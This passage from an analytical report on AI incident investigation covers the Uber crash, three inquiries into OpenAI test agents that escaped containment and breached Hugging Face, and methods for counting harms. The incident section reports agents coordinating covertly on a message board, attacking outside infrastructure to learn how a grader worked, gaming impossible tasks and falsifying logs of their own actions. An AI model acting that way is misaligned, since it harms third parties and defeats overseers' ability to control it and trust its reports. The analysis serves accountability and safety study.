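There is also good evidence that the brakes would have stopped the car or slowed it considerably, so the finding passes the test comfortably. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. The variations were not a random sample, so this does not mean that she had an 85% chance of escaping unharmed. The simulation also assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo of the same model either stopped in time or slowed down considerably.

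Other findings fail it, such as the NTSB's criticism of Uber for never giving the operator the drug tests its own policy required. The missing tests may be evidence of a careless company, but they did not contribute to Herzberg's death, because the NTSB also concluded that drugs had not impaired the operator.

The test becomes harder to apply further up the organisation. To save Herzberg through the brakes, a safety division would have had to notice the problem with them, object, and win the argument against engineers who wanted to keep testing. Suppose, for illustration, that it had an even chance of doing all this, and that working brakes had a 90% chance of preventing her death. It would then have had a 45% chance of saving her this way, plus some chance of saving her in other ways, such as by keeping the second operator. Uber did create a safety department after the crash, and it restored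 the brakes, but by then somebody had died and the company's priorities had changed, so this doesn't show that a safety division would have succeeded earlier.

Commercial pressure is one step further back in the chain of causes. According to the press reports, engineers removed the software's own emergency braking a few days after managers set the target for passenger comfort. The timing suggests that the target led to the change. But Uber justified the change as a safety measure to avoid surprising other drivers, and a car that brakes sharply for no reason can cause a collision. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need the messages in which the engineers discussed the change, and would then have to judge whether they would have made it without a deadline.

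## How far the inquiries into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident went

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. No equivalent of the NTSB exists to investigate, so outsiders have depended largely on what OpenAI chose to share. By early November, three groups had published analyses: OpenAI, a team from METR and Redwood Research, and a group writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

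### What OpenAI's staff saw and did

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives dates for most of the human decisions. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but from May some of them were using a shared internal service as an improvised message board.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team noticed an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no action |
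| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a test whose agents were using the board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 to 7 July | After an outage, responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the service | They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they knew of and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 10 to 13 July | OpenAI describes no alert during the breach of Hugging Face | None |
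| 16 and 17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 to 21 July | Another alert led staff to connect their agents to the breach | They began stopping the tests, told Hugging Face and made a public statement |
| 23 to 29 July | One more copy of the model turned up after the main shutdown | They reported the model family shut down by 23 July, ended training and use of the main model on 25 July, and shut down the last copy on 29 July |

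In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, the Princeton group (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses the same disclosures to describe a 64-day sequence of failures, from 26 May to 29 July. Most of their dates match OpenAI's, but some need qualifying. OpenAI places the first sighting only "around the same time" as 26 May. Agents found login details for Hugging Face accounts on 10 July, but broke into the company's own infrastructure between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, 54 days after 26 May.

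Nguyen and colleagues make a more serious mistake about 27 June. They write that roughly 1,200 agents were exchanging over 70,000 messages and files on the board that on-call staff decided to leave running. Those figures come from METR and describe a second board, which agents set up on 8 July after OpenAI had wiped the first. Nobody has published a count for the first board, so we can't tell how alarming it would have seemed to staff in June.

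In the corrected timeline, one team saw the message board in May, and responders identified it again in June. Yet according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the 5 July compromise did not know about the board or what the messages between agents meant. They wiped the board only as a side effect of rebuilding the service. As in Fargo, information did not reach the people who needed it, and OpenAI does not explain why.

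OpenAI's two publications differ slightly on how much this mattered. In the technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it uses "should" instead of "could" and lists weak escalation as a contributing factor.

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the breach. When staff stopped tests in early July, they fixed what they had found and restarted two days later, and the agents got out by another route. A pause in June could have ended the same way unless somebody had used it to read what the agents were writing. The May sighting may have been the better chance to prevent the breach, because OpenAI was still training the model that later drove the attack. OpenAI has since found that training reinforced this kind of unauthorised communication.

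### Three inquiries with different questions

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What happened, why did the safeguards fail, and what should change? | What did the agents do, and what was their reasoning? | Which human decisions led to this, and who answers for them? |
| Access | Its own staff, systems and records | About 1,300 transcripts, the board's messages and nine OpenAI researchers, over six days | Published documents |
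| Period | Spring to 29 July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the evidence from 7 July on | 26 May to 29 July |
| Conclusion | Containment, monitoring, training and incident response all need strengthening | Agents cooperated on a large scale to cheat, often aware that they were exceeding their task | Ordinary failures of safeguards and management, for which the company can be held accountable |

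**OpenAI** had far more access than anyone else, and it used this access to run experiments. It had tested the agents without many of the protections its customers get, to measure the most the models could do. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. Adding the instructions and surrounding software from its public products cut this tendency more than 100-fold. The result is preliminary and comes from the company itself, but it is much better evidence about a safeguard than a log could provide.

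Based on the findings, OpenAI promised tighter isolation, automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and training that rewards an agent for stopping when a task is impossible. It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

OpenAI says that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But staff had already received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and let the run continue, so an earlier warning helps only if people respond to it differently. The more relevant change is a new rule that responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The responders in June had correctly identified what the agents were doing, so they could hardly have called the alert a false alarm.

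OpenAI limits its report to "technical lessons" and said in August that it was still reviewing the operating practices behind its response. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the report includes almost none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. This is a real gap, because readers learn that on-call staff thought the June run could continue, but not what they believed the risk was, whom they asked, or whether anyone disagreed.

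**METR and Redwood Research** sent three investigators to OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven agreed questions, including which models took part, how they worked together and whether they hid their actions. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

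OpenAI also set the period under investigation. It was nominally 18 days, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. The decisions of 27 June and 5 to 7 July fell within the period, but the agreed questions did not cover the people who made them.

The three investigators had only six days. To read all the transcripts themselves, each would have had to read about 72 a day, and many ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself provided about 5% of the agents. METR acknowledges that the model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled the investigators without their knowing.

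The choice of evidence also affected what the investigators found. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They did not get the nearly 1,200 transcripts selected by whether the agent had used the message board until their third visit. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that their understanding of what the agents were trying to do "shifted greatly" as a result. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, the investigators would have published a different account, and outsiders would have had no way to notice.

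Jackson and Ford's main objection is that the company under investigation chose the investigators and decided what they saw. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it was aware while drafting that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

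There is a good case for accepting these terms. OpenAI had no obligation to let anybody in, and it twice invited the team back to fix gaps the team had pointed out. The report came out 37 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the breach, and a week before the company launched its next model, GPT-6 Astra. An inquiry that took 20 months, as the NTSB's did, would have finished in 2028. METR also states its exclusions plainly, so no reader should take the report as a verdict on OpenAI's management.

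### Model behaviour and management decisions

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling a model "rogue" or "misaligned" because these words imply that it has intentions of its own. In their view, a model's outputs result from people's decisions, and investigators should start with those people. Investigators who start with the model's strange behaviour may help the company defend itself, since strange behaviour sounds like something nobody could have foreseen.

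The timeline is the best argument for their approach. Investigators can ask why staff let a run continue in June, or why two days were enough in July, without a theory of what the agents wanted. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026), from a campaign critical of OpenAI, adds questions about earlier decisions, such as how to test a model of unknown ability and whether to supervise it. The answers would also remain useful for longer. OpenAI has locked away the model that drove the attack, but the teams and rules that dealt with the alerts will have to deal with alerts about the next model.

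The group goes beyond the evidence in describing the May warning as "ignored" and the June alert as "overridden". OpenAI reports that a team saw something in May, which leaves open whether the team told anyone. In June, responders investigated the alert and made a judgement that turned out badly. They may have been careless, or they may have acted reasonably without the May information. Nguyen and colleagues also find it telling that OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers, but the reasons for the dismissals are disputed.

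One reason to study the agents themselves is that they behaved differently under the same managers and the same weak safeguards, so management cannot explain the differences. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some of the others had probably stopped running by then, but OpenAI quotes several that considered joining and declined on ethical grounds.

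The agents differed in how hard their tasks were. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On average, each of them came up about 47 times as often as each of the other tasks. A company that knows this can remove impossible tasks or give agents a safe way to abandon them.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Early accounts described agents stealing answers to a test. METR found that many already had their answers but expected an automatic grader to reject any obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this grader worked, a motive that keeping the answers out of reach would not have removed. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they gained nothing.

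The agents' behaviour also affects how far a manager or a court can rely on their logs as evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained small experiments in which agents falsified the record of their own actions.

METR's agreed questions did not cover training, but METR wants investigators to search the training data for similar episodes, and to retrain models with parts of the data removed to see whether the behaviour disappears, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls the attack a major warning that might be the last.

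Still, as Rose pointed out, comparing agents with one another cannot show the effect of anything they all shared, such as missing safeguards or a slow response from staff. OpenAI got around this for the safeguards by running new tests with them switched on, and the result is the best support for Nguyen and colleagues' claim that people could have controlled these agents. Nobody can rerun June under different management, so investigators need messages, rotas and interviews to explain management's part. None of the three inquiries published any from the people who made the decisions.

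### Placing the findings on an AcciMap

Further allegations came from outside the three inquiries. The think tank CNAS (2026) repeats an OpenAI employee's remark to *TIME* that "related incidents have been happening for a while." US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), in a letter of 9 September, cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 messages from agents on an abandoned German website. The researchers suggest that OpenAI knew about this by June and cut off access. If so, the company's timeline omits another point at which staff could have recognised the problem.

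The table sorts the evidence by the levels of an AcciMap. Competition has its own row because it presses on every level.

| Level | Documented | Alleged | No evidence in the three inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside pressure | Nothing | Blumenthal suggests that OpenAI put performance and profit first with Astra, after the breach | **Competition** |
| Government and regulators | Nothing | Nothing | Whether any official knew how OpenAI ran such tests |
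| Company management | Key safeguards and monitors did not cover these tests; leaders did not know about the message board on 5 July | Related incidents had been happening "for a while" | **Deadlines; staffing; rewards for staff** |
| Technical and operational management | On-call staff let the run continue on 27 June; testing resumed on 7 July | Staff knew by June about the German website | **Authority to stop a run**; the reasons for both decisions |
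| Agents and events | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack | Agents used still more websites to coordinate | The full number of similar incidents |
| Equipment and surroundings | Separate tests shared one internal service; 198 tasks had never been solved | Nothing | Nothing that bears on management |

The bottom of the map is full and the top is nearly empty, much as one would expect from the questions the investigators asked. An empty cell shows only that nobody published evidence, so the map does not establish either that competition caused the breach or that it played no part.

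Deadlines may not explain the quick restart in July, though they are the obvious candidate. OpenAI did not intend to release the model that drove the attack, so a launch date for that model can't explain the hurry. Staff also had a safety reason to resume the tests, which were meant to show what safeguards future models would need. But results from a research model could have affected the schedule for a later one. By late August OpenAI was delaying Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company could evidently accept a delay after a public breach, but we can't infer from this what it would have accepted in June.

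*Staffing* deserves a closer look because, by the dates in OpenAI's report, all three alerts came on weekends: Saturday 27 June, Sunday 5 July (in the middle of a holiday) and Sunday 19 July. A small weekend team might have been slower to involve the people who had seen the message board in May. But three alerts could fall on weekends by chance, and a full weekday team might have made the same decisions. An inquiry could start with the on-call rota and a record of whom the responders contacted.

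OpenAI's promise of clearer rules on who can stop a run suggests that the old rules were unclear. It does not show that anyone wanted to stop the run on 27 June but lacked the authority. The on-call staff advised against stopping it, so they may have had enough authority and misjudged the risk. If so, better information would help more than new powers.

OpenAI has published a detailed account of how its training rewarded agents for cheating, but nothing about what it rewards in its staff. An engineer who halts an expensive run over an anomaly that turns out to be harmless might lose a colleague's goodwill, miss a target, or be thanked. Interviews with people who had stopped earlier runs, and a count of how often anyone had done so, could help show which of these happens.

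### Official inquiries still open

Officials can demand the evidence that the three groups lacked, and many have begun to. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports another. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a joint demand from 15 states. Members of a Senate subcommittee have written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Nguyen and colleagues also list inquiries in Montana and Florida.

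Several of these inquiries go beyond one breach. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has demanded records on safety incidents from both companies. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI disclosed six other incidents in September and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems.

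Delaware's Department of Justice served its own subpoena in November, a year after approving OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). The department's interest could therefore extend to how OpenAI governs itself. The European Commission's investigation was also still under way in late November.

Subpoenas are demands for evidence, not findings, and the people issuing them are mostly looking for broken laws rather than for ways to prevent the next incident. Staff who might have spoken freely to an investigator like the NTSB have reason to speak through lawyers in these inquiries, and the documents may stay sealed if a case settles. Some officials also seem to have reached a conclusion already. Alabama's announcement describes its subject as OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards",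 although the company had at least a monitoring tool and on-call staff who investigated its alerts.

Blumenthal's letter is narrower and more useful for identifying structural causes. He asked when OpenAI learned that its agents were using outside websites, when the board's Safety and Security Committee heard about the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. Dated answers would show how senior the people who received the warnings before 7 July were. To find out why testing resumed that day, an investigator would also need the messages that approved it.

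## Finding patterns across many reports

Even with a complete account of the Hugging Face breach, we would not know whether such breaches are becoming more common, or whether other companies have them for the same reasons. Finding out requires comparing many events. Counting records is only a start, because the number of database entries about a harm can double in a year even if AI has not become more dangerous.

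### What a count is made of

Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three quantities. One is *exposure*, the number of uses, decisions or people that could have led to harm. Another is the amount of harm per use. The last is the share of harms that somebody notices, reports and records. Multiplying them gives the count:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × share recorded

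Suppose people hold a million conversations with a chatbot in a year, 1 in 1,000 goes badly, and 1 in 100 of the bad ones reaches a database. The database will gain 10 records. If it gains 20 the next year, people may have held twice as many conversations, the conversations may have gone badly twice as often, or journalists may have reported twice the share of bad ones. The chatbot could also have become safer, since four times as many conversations going badly half as often would produce 20 records too.

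The share of harms that a database records is especially hard to estimate. For a harm to enter a database, it has to be detectable, somebody has to recognise that AI played a part, and a record has to survive. That record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. Even if half of the harms that reached each of these six stages got through it, the database would contain only 1 in 64. Dull harms and those not covered by the English-language press are the most likely to drop out.

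Duplicates distort the count further. The OECD's monitor groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so an article that comes out a week later can turn up as a new incident. Software may help editors catch these duplicates. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) trained language models on the AI Incident Database to match a new article to the incident it describes. Matching improved by 15 to 25 percentage points when the models used the article's text as well as its title. But this method sorts articles by event, and two wrongful arrests that sound almost identical in the press may have different management failures behind them.

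### Exposure and harm as separate estimates

Mengesha and colleagues propose that an analyst begin with a *monitoring question*, which has the form "Among [subjects] that [have some opportunity for harm], how many [harmful events] per [period]?" The subjects can be people, systems or conversations. This formula is useful because it makes the analyst choose a denominator before looking at any numbers.

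The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two consecutive periods, and grades the evidence for each estimate:

- **Tier 1:** an authoritative source gives the number directly, as official crash filings do.
- **Tier 2:** the analyst combines several partial sources. Incident databases supply a minimum, because the true harm cannot be less than what is already on record.
- **Tier 3:** experts suggest a plausible range.
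- **Tier 4:** the analyst declines to answer, because the experts' range covers more than a factor of 100 or they cannot agree on one.

The weaker of the two grades applies to the result. Finally, the analyst compares the trend in exposure with the trend in harm per use, which gives four possible trajectories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | *Escalating*: needs urgent attention | *Concentrating*: needs measures aimed at those still exposed |
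| **Harm per use falling** | *Mitigating*: safeguards may be working, so keep watching | *Receding*: may need nothing more |

If either trend is too uncertain, the question is *unclassifiable*.

If a database misses the same share of harms every year, its totals will be too low, but comparisons between years will still be accurate. A database that records 1% of harms every year, for example, will give totals 100 times too low but the right ratio between one year and the next. The ratio will be wrong if the share recorded changes, as it probably does when a kind of harm becomes a popular news story.

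### The chatbot estimate

In their main example, Mengesha and colleagues ask about conversations in which American users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They want to know in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them, in 2024 and in 2025. Nobody publishes that number, so they built it up from partial sources:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, multiplied by the American share of about 18%, and scaled the result up to cover other chatbots. This gave 34 million American users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
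2. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that percentage to all chatbots throughout both years gave 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. From OpenAI's tests of its successive models, they assumed that 60% of responses were poor until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

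The table sets the results beside the harm they found in the AI Incident Database.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Poor responses | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Poor responses per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Harm in the database's matching entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | × 5,000 to 55,000 |

By these estimates, a conversation about suicide was much less likely to include a poor response in 2025, but the total number of poor responses rose by two-thirds because so many more people had these conversations. Because the rate fell, the trajectory is labelled "mitigating", which could mislead anyone who did not also see the totals.

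Someone with only the database would have reached a very different conclusion. Its 2024 figure comes from two suicides. Its 12 matching entries for 2025 are six cases involving individual people, three reports of safety tests and three composite narratives about general patterns. Two of the composite narratives account for nearly all of the increase. One is about OpenAI's figures on its users, and the other is about chatbot characters designed to promote harms such as suicide. The third covers a warning from the American Psychological Association. The OECD's monitor had 8 matching entries in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but only one case in 2024 and three in 2025 remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed its composite narratives and duplicates.

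Analysts should still keep composite narratives, but separate them from entries about single events. OpenAI's figures appear to be the source of both the misleading jump in the database and the best available estimate of exposure.

#### How far to trust it

The estimate depends heavily on one company, OpenAI. Mengesha and colleagues assume that users of every chatbot bring up suicide as often as ChatGPT's users do, and that this rate was the same in early 2024 as in October 2025. They also assume that all chatbots improved when OpenAI's did. That last assumption is hard to believe, since a new OpenAI model would not have changed the answers on Character.AI, a rival platform popular with teenagers.

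But the main finding holds even after a harsh correction. If the other companies had 40% of the conversations in 2025 and did not improve at all, there would have been about 5.3 million poor responses, or 44% of the relevant conversations, which is well below 60%.

The 60% is probably too high, because OpenAI measured it on conversations chosen to be "challenging". If ordinary conversations are easier, both years' totals are too large. The fall in the rate would still be real if the overestimate stayed about the same.

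Annual totals also don't show how harm changed within 2025. On the same assumptions, chatbots gave about 130,000 poor responses in January 2024, more than 600,000 in July 2025 and about 130,000 again in December 2025. Total harm would then have returned to its January 2024 level by December 2025, even though the total for 2025 was two-thirds higher than for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses a rise and fall within a single period.

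They also calculated how uncertain the label is, allowing the harm estimates to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. This put 58.6% of the weight on "mitigating", 31.6% on "unclassifiable" and 9.8% on "escalating". The method deliberately moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is in doubt, so these weights are not ordinary probabilities. Without that step, the same inputs give about an 82% chance that the rate fell by more than 5%.

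### When nobody counts the uses

The method works best for driverless cars, because American companies must report the cars' crashes to the federal vehicle safety regulator. They reported 537 crashes involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The distance the cars drove rose from an estimated 57 million miles to 187 million, so the crash rate fell from about 9.4 per million miles to 5.4.

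The method gives no answer for arrests like Angela Lipps's. Mengesha and colleagues judged that the matching entries in the AI Incident Database cover six wrongful arrests in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two in each of those years, so only the first source shows an increase. The data on how much police use facial recognition are even weaker. A survey found that 20% of a sample of 268 cities used it in 2020, and a reasonable extrapolation is 27% by 2024. But these figures count a city that runs one search a year the same as a city that runs thousands, and nobody keeps a national record of searches by state and local police. Mengesha and colleagues therefore classed the question as unclassifiable. This result is still useful because it shows that legislators would have to ask police how many searches they run.

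Trends in deliberate harm are even harder to judge, because criminals do not disclose how often they attempt it. The database's entries on investment scams that used deepfakes cover between 13 and 1,101 victims in 2024, and between 23 and 970,166 in 2025. Because these ranges are so wide and failed attempts are not counted, Mengesha and colleagues again declined to choose a trajectory.

### Groups that report more than their share

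Exposure is easier to account for when all the reports concern one system and its operator knows who uses it. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for such cases. It is meant for individuals' complaints about, for example, one lender's loan decisions, not for catalogues of news stories. It looks for groups that the system harms more often than average, even though many harmed people never file a report.

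The test uses four quantities:

- The *reference share* is the group's share of everyone who uses the system.
- The *report share* is the group's share of the people who report harm.
- The *threshold*, written β, is how many times larger than the reference share the report share must be to raise an alarm.
- The *reporting-bias bound*, written b, is the most by which the group could exceed the average in reports per actual harm. It covers both a greater willingness to complain and mistaken complaints.

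Suppose a system has 10,000 users, 1,000 of them in a certain group, and receives 400 reports, 70 of them from that group. The group's share of users (the reference share) is 10%, and its share of reports (the report share) is 17.5%, which is 1.75 times as large. Equivalently, the group files 7 reports per 100 members, compared with an average of 4 per 100 users.

The number of reports per person equals the number of harms per person multiplied by the number of reports per harm. The same is true of the group's figures relative to the average:

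report share ÷ reference share = relative risk × relative reporting

*Relative risk* here means the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the left-hand side is at least β and relative reporting is at most b, then relative risk is at least β ÷ b. In the example, if the group over-reports by no more than 25%, its relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4, so its members suffer harm at least 40% more often than the average user. The average includes the group, so compared with everybody else the minimum is about 47%.

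The weak point is b, because nobody can calculate it from the reports. If the group over-reported by 75%, the bound would fall to 1 and the 70 reports would not be evidence of extra harm.

#### Looking at the data every day

An operator would want to run this test as reports come in rather than wait a year for an answer. But an ordinary statistical test has a fixed chance of a false alarm each time an analyst runs it, so repeating it every day will eventually produce one. A *sequential test* sets a stricter standard that keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level, however often the analyst runs it.

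One version that Dai and colleagues tried works like a series of bets. Suppose the reference share is 10% and the threshold is 1.5, so the alarm should sound only if the group's true report share is above 15%. The analyst starts with an imaginary dollar. At the boldest permitted stake, each report from the group multiplies the money by 1.85, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85. If the true share is exactly 15%, the multipliers average out to 1, so the analyst can't expect to make money. The chance of ever turning the dollar into $10 is then at most 1 in 10. A large balance is therefore good evidence that the group's share is above 15%.

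Checking many groups creates more opportunities for a false alarm, so the analyst has to require a larger fortune before raising an alarm. For 29 groups and an overall false-alarm chance of 10%, the target is $290. Because winnings compound, the higher target delays a true alarm much less than one might expect.

#### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on real reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from a US national database that combines voluntary reports from patients with compulsory ones from manufacturers and health workers. The researchers divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, set the threshold at 2 and fed in the reports in the order they had arrived. The betting test would have identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on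 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were most at risk.

This result is impressive, but Dai and colleagues knew which illness to look for. A monitor in early 2021 might have had to watch a thousand symptoms. By the same arithmetic, the target would rise from $290 to $290,000, but because winnings compound, reaching it would take only a little over twice as many reports. Young men would probably still have stood out that spring.

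The mortgage test used real loan applications from 2019 and simulated complaints. Dai and colleagues counted a refusal by one of three large lenders as harm if the applicant's debts were low compared with their income. They invented several patterns of complaining and tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. In the most helpful pattern, 90% of these financially healthy applicants complained when refused, compared with 10% of those in the worst financial position. In the least helpful pattern, the percentages were reversed.

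With a threshold of 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 638 complaints in the helpful pattern and 403 in the unhelpful one. The groups it identified had actual risks of 1.70 and 1.65 times the average. Higher thresholds required far more complaints, with averages of about 16,400 and 4,600 at a threshold of 1.8.

The simulation also shows that the mathematical guarantee is weak when reporting is badly skewed. In the unhelpful pattern, one group over-reported by a factor of 2.7, so even crossing a threshold of 1.8 would prove only that its relative risk was at least 0.67. The betting test still identified harmed groups, but a faster, less strict version did not always. At a threshold of 1.6, the first groups the faster version flagged had an average relative risk of just 1.05. Dai and colleagues could see this because they had the full records of who had been refused,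 but a regulator with only the complaints could not have.

### Harm that falls on everyone

If a new version of a chatbot gives bad advice ten times as often as the old one to all kinds of users, complaints rise tenfold in every group. Each group's report share stays equal to its reference share, so the test won't raise an alarm at any threshold above 1. The test compares groups with one another, so it misses whatever affects them all equally, a limitation Rose described.

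Analysts can partly get around this by grouping something other than people. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping medicines by manufacturing batch, and an AI company could group complaints by model version. If a new version of a chatbot had a flaw that the old one lacked, its share of complaints would exceed its share of use, as long as some users still had the old version. But this would not reveal a flaw that all versions shared.

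Drug regulators have long received reports of suspected side effects without knowing how many people took each drug or how many reactions went unreported, so they often compare the reports about one drug with the reports about others. A common measure is the *proportional reporting ratio*. If liver injury is mentioned in 25 of the 500 reports about one drug (5%) and in 1,000 of the 100,000 reports about all other drugs (1%), the ratio is 5. A widely used rule of thumb treats a ratio of at least 2 as a *signal*, meaning a possible link that deserves investigation, if there are three or more cases and chance is an unlikely explanation.

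A regulator could do the same with chatbots by checking whether self-harm makes up an unusually large share of the complaints about one product. It would not need usage figures, which companies rarely publish. But that share could also be high because the product attracted few other complaints. And if all the leading chatbots had the same fault, none would stand out, because the share would be high for all of them.

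An analyst looking for a harm that every product causes needs a comparison from outside those products. Vaccine monitors often use the historical rate of an illness. In one study that Dai and colleagues cite, the expected number of myocarditis cases was no more than 2 per million doses. At that rate, 100 cases after 10 million doses would be at least five times the expected number, even if they were spread evenly across all groups and brands. This comparison is possible because people had myocarditis before there was a vaccine. Suicide also has a historical rate from before chatbots, but bad advice from chatbots does not. The nearest substitute might be to have trained counsellors answer a sample of the same messages and compare their mistakes with the chatbot's.

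### Counting causes at a nuclear plant

All these methods look for an excess of harm. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American power reactors, also looks for causes that recur. Its inspectors write up a *finding* when a plant has failed to meet a requirement or one of its own standards, could have foreseen and prevented the failure, and the matter is more than minor. They then record whether the finding reflects a weakness in one of three *cross-cutting areas*:

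- human performance, which includes resources, procedures and the planning of work;
- problem identification and resolution, meaning how well the plant finds and fixes its own faults;
- the safety-conscious work environment, meaning whether staff feel free to raise concerns.

Guidance from the NRC (2013) gives the example of technicians who cleaned a battery charger but did not check its cables for damage, because the plant had put off those checks and left them out of the work order. The NRC's inspectors can link this finding to how the plant organised its work, but most AI incident forms would have room only for the unchecked cables.

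The tag is supposed to describe the plant as it is now. Under the NRC's *Issue Screening* (2026), it normally applies only if the failure happened within the last three years and the plant has not corrected the underlying weakness.

The current thresholds are in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026). Twice a year, officials count the tagged findings at each site over the previous 12 months. Twenty findings in human performance, or 12 in problem identification and resolution, make a *theme*. If the same theme appears in three consecutive reviews, the NRC opens a *cross-cutting issue*. Here is how that might go at an invented plant:

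| Period reviewed | Human performance findings | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| January to December 2026 | 12 + 10 = 22 | Notes the theme in its letter to the plant |
| July 2026 to June 2027 | 10 + 11 = 21 | Notes it again and considers a closer look at the plant's remedies |
| January to December 2027 | 11 + 9 = 20 | Opens a cross-cutting issue and states what would close it |

Successive periods overlap by six months, so the three reviews cover two years and 42 findings. Each finding could have very low safety significance by itself. If the issue is still open at the next review, the NRC may ask the plant to commission an independent assessment of its safety culture. If it persists after that, senior officials may go to the company's board.

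The NRC treats staff's fear of speaking up as much more urgent. A single finding is enough to make a theme if it affected more than one person, and so is a formal NRC letter about a "chilling effect" at the plant. This seems sensible, because a plant whose staff keep quiet will find fewer of its own faults, which may make its other counts look better than they should. However, the NRC allows more time to fix the problem, and normally opens an issue only at the fourth consecutive review.

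#### Fewer inspections, fewer findings

The number of findings depends on how hard people look. In March 2026, the NRC voted for a leaner inspection system. Together with earlier changes and proposed changes to security inspections, it will cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* describes this as a drop from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245.

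If findings fell in proportion to the hours, the invented plant would have 14, 13 and 12 findings instead of 22, 21 and 20. It would never reach the threshold of 20, although nothing about it had improved. A threshold of about 12 would be as strict under the new hours as 20 was under the old ones, but the manual issued in May 2026, after the vote, sets the threshold at 20.

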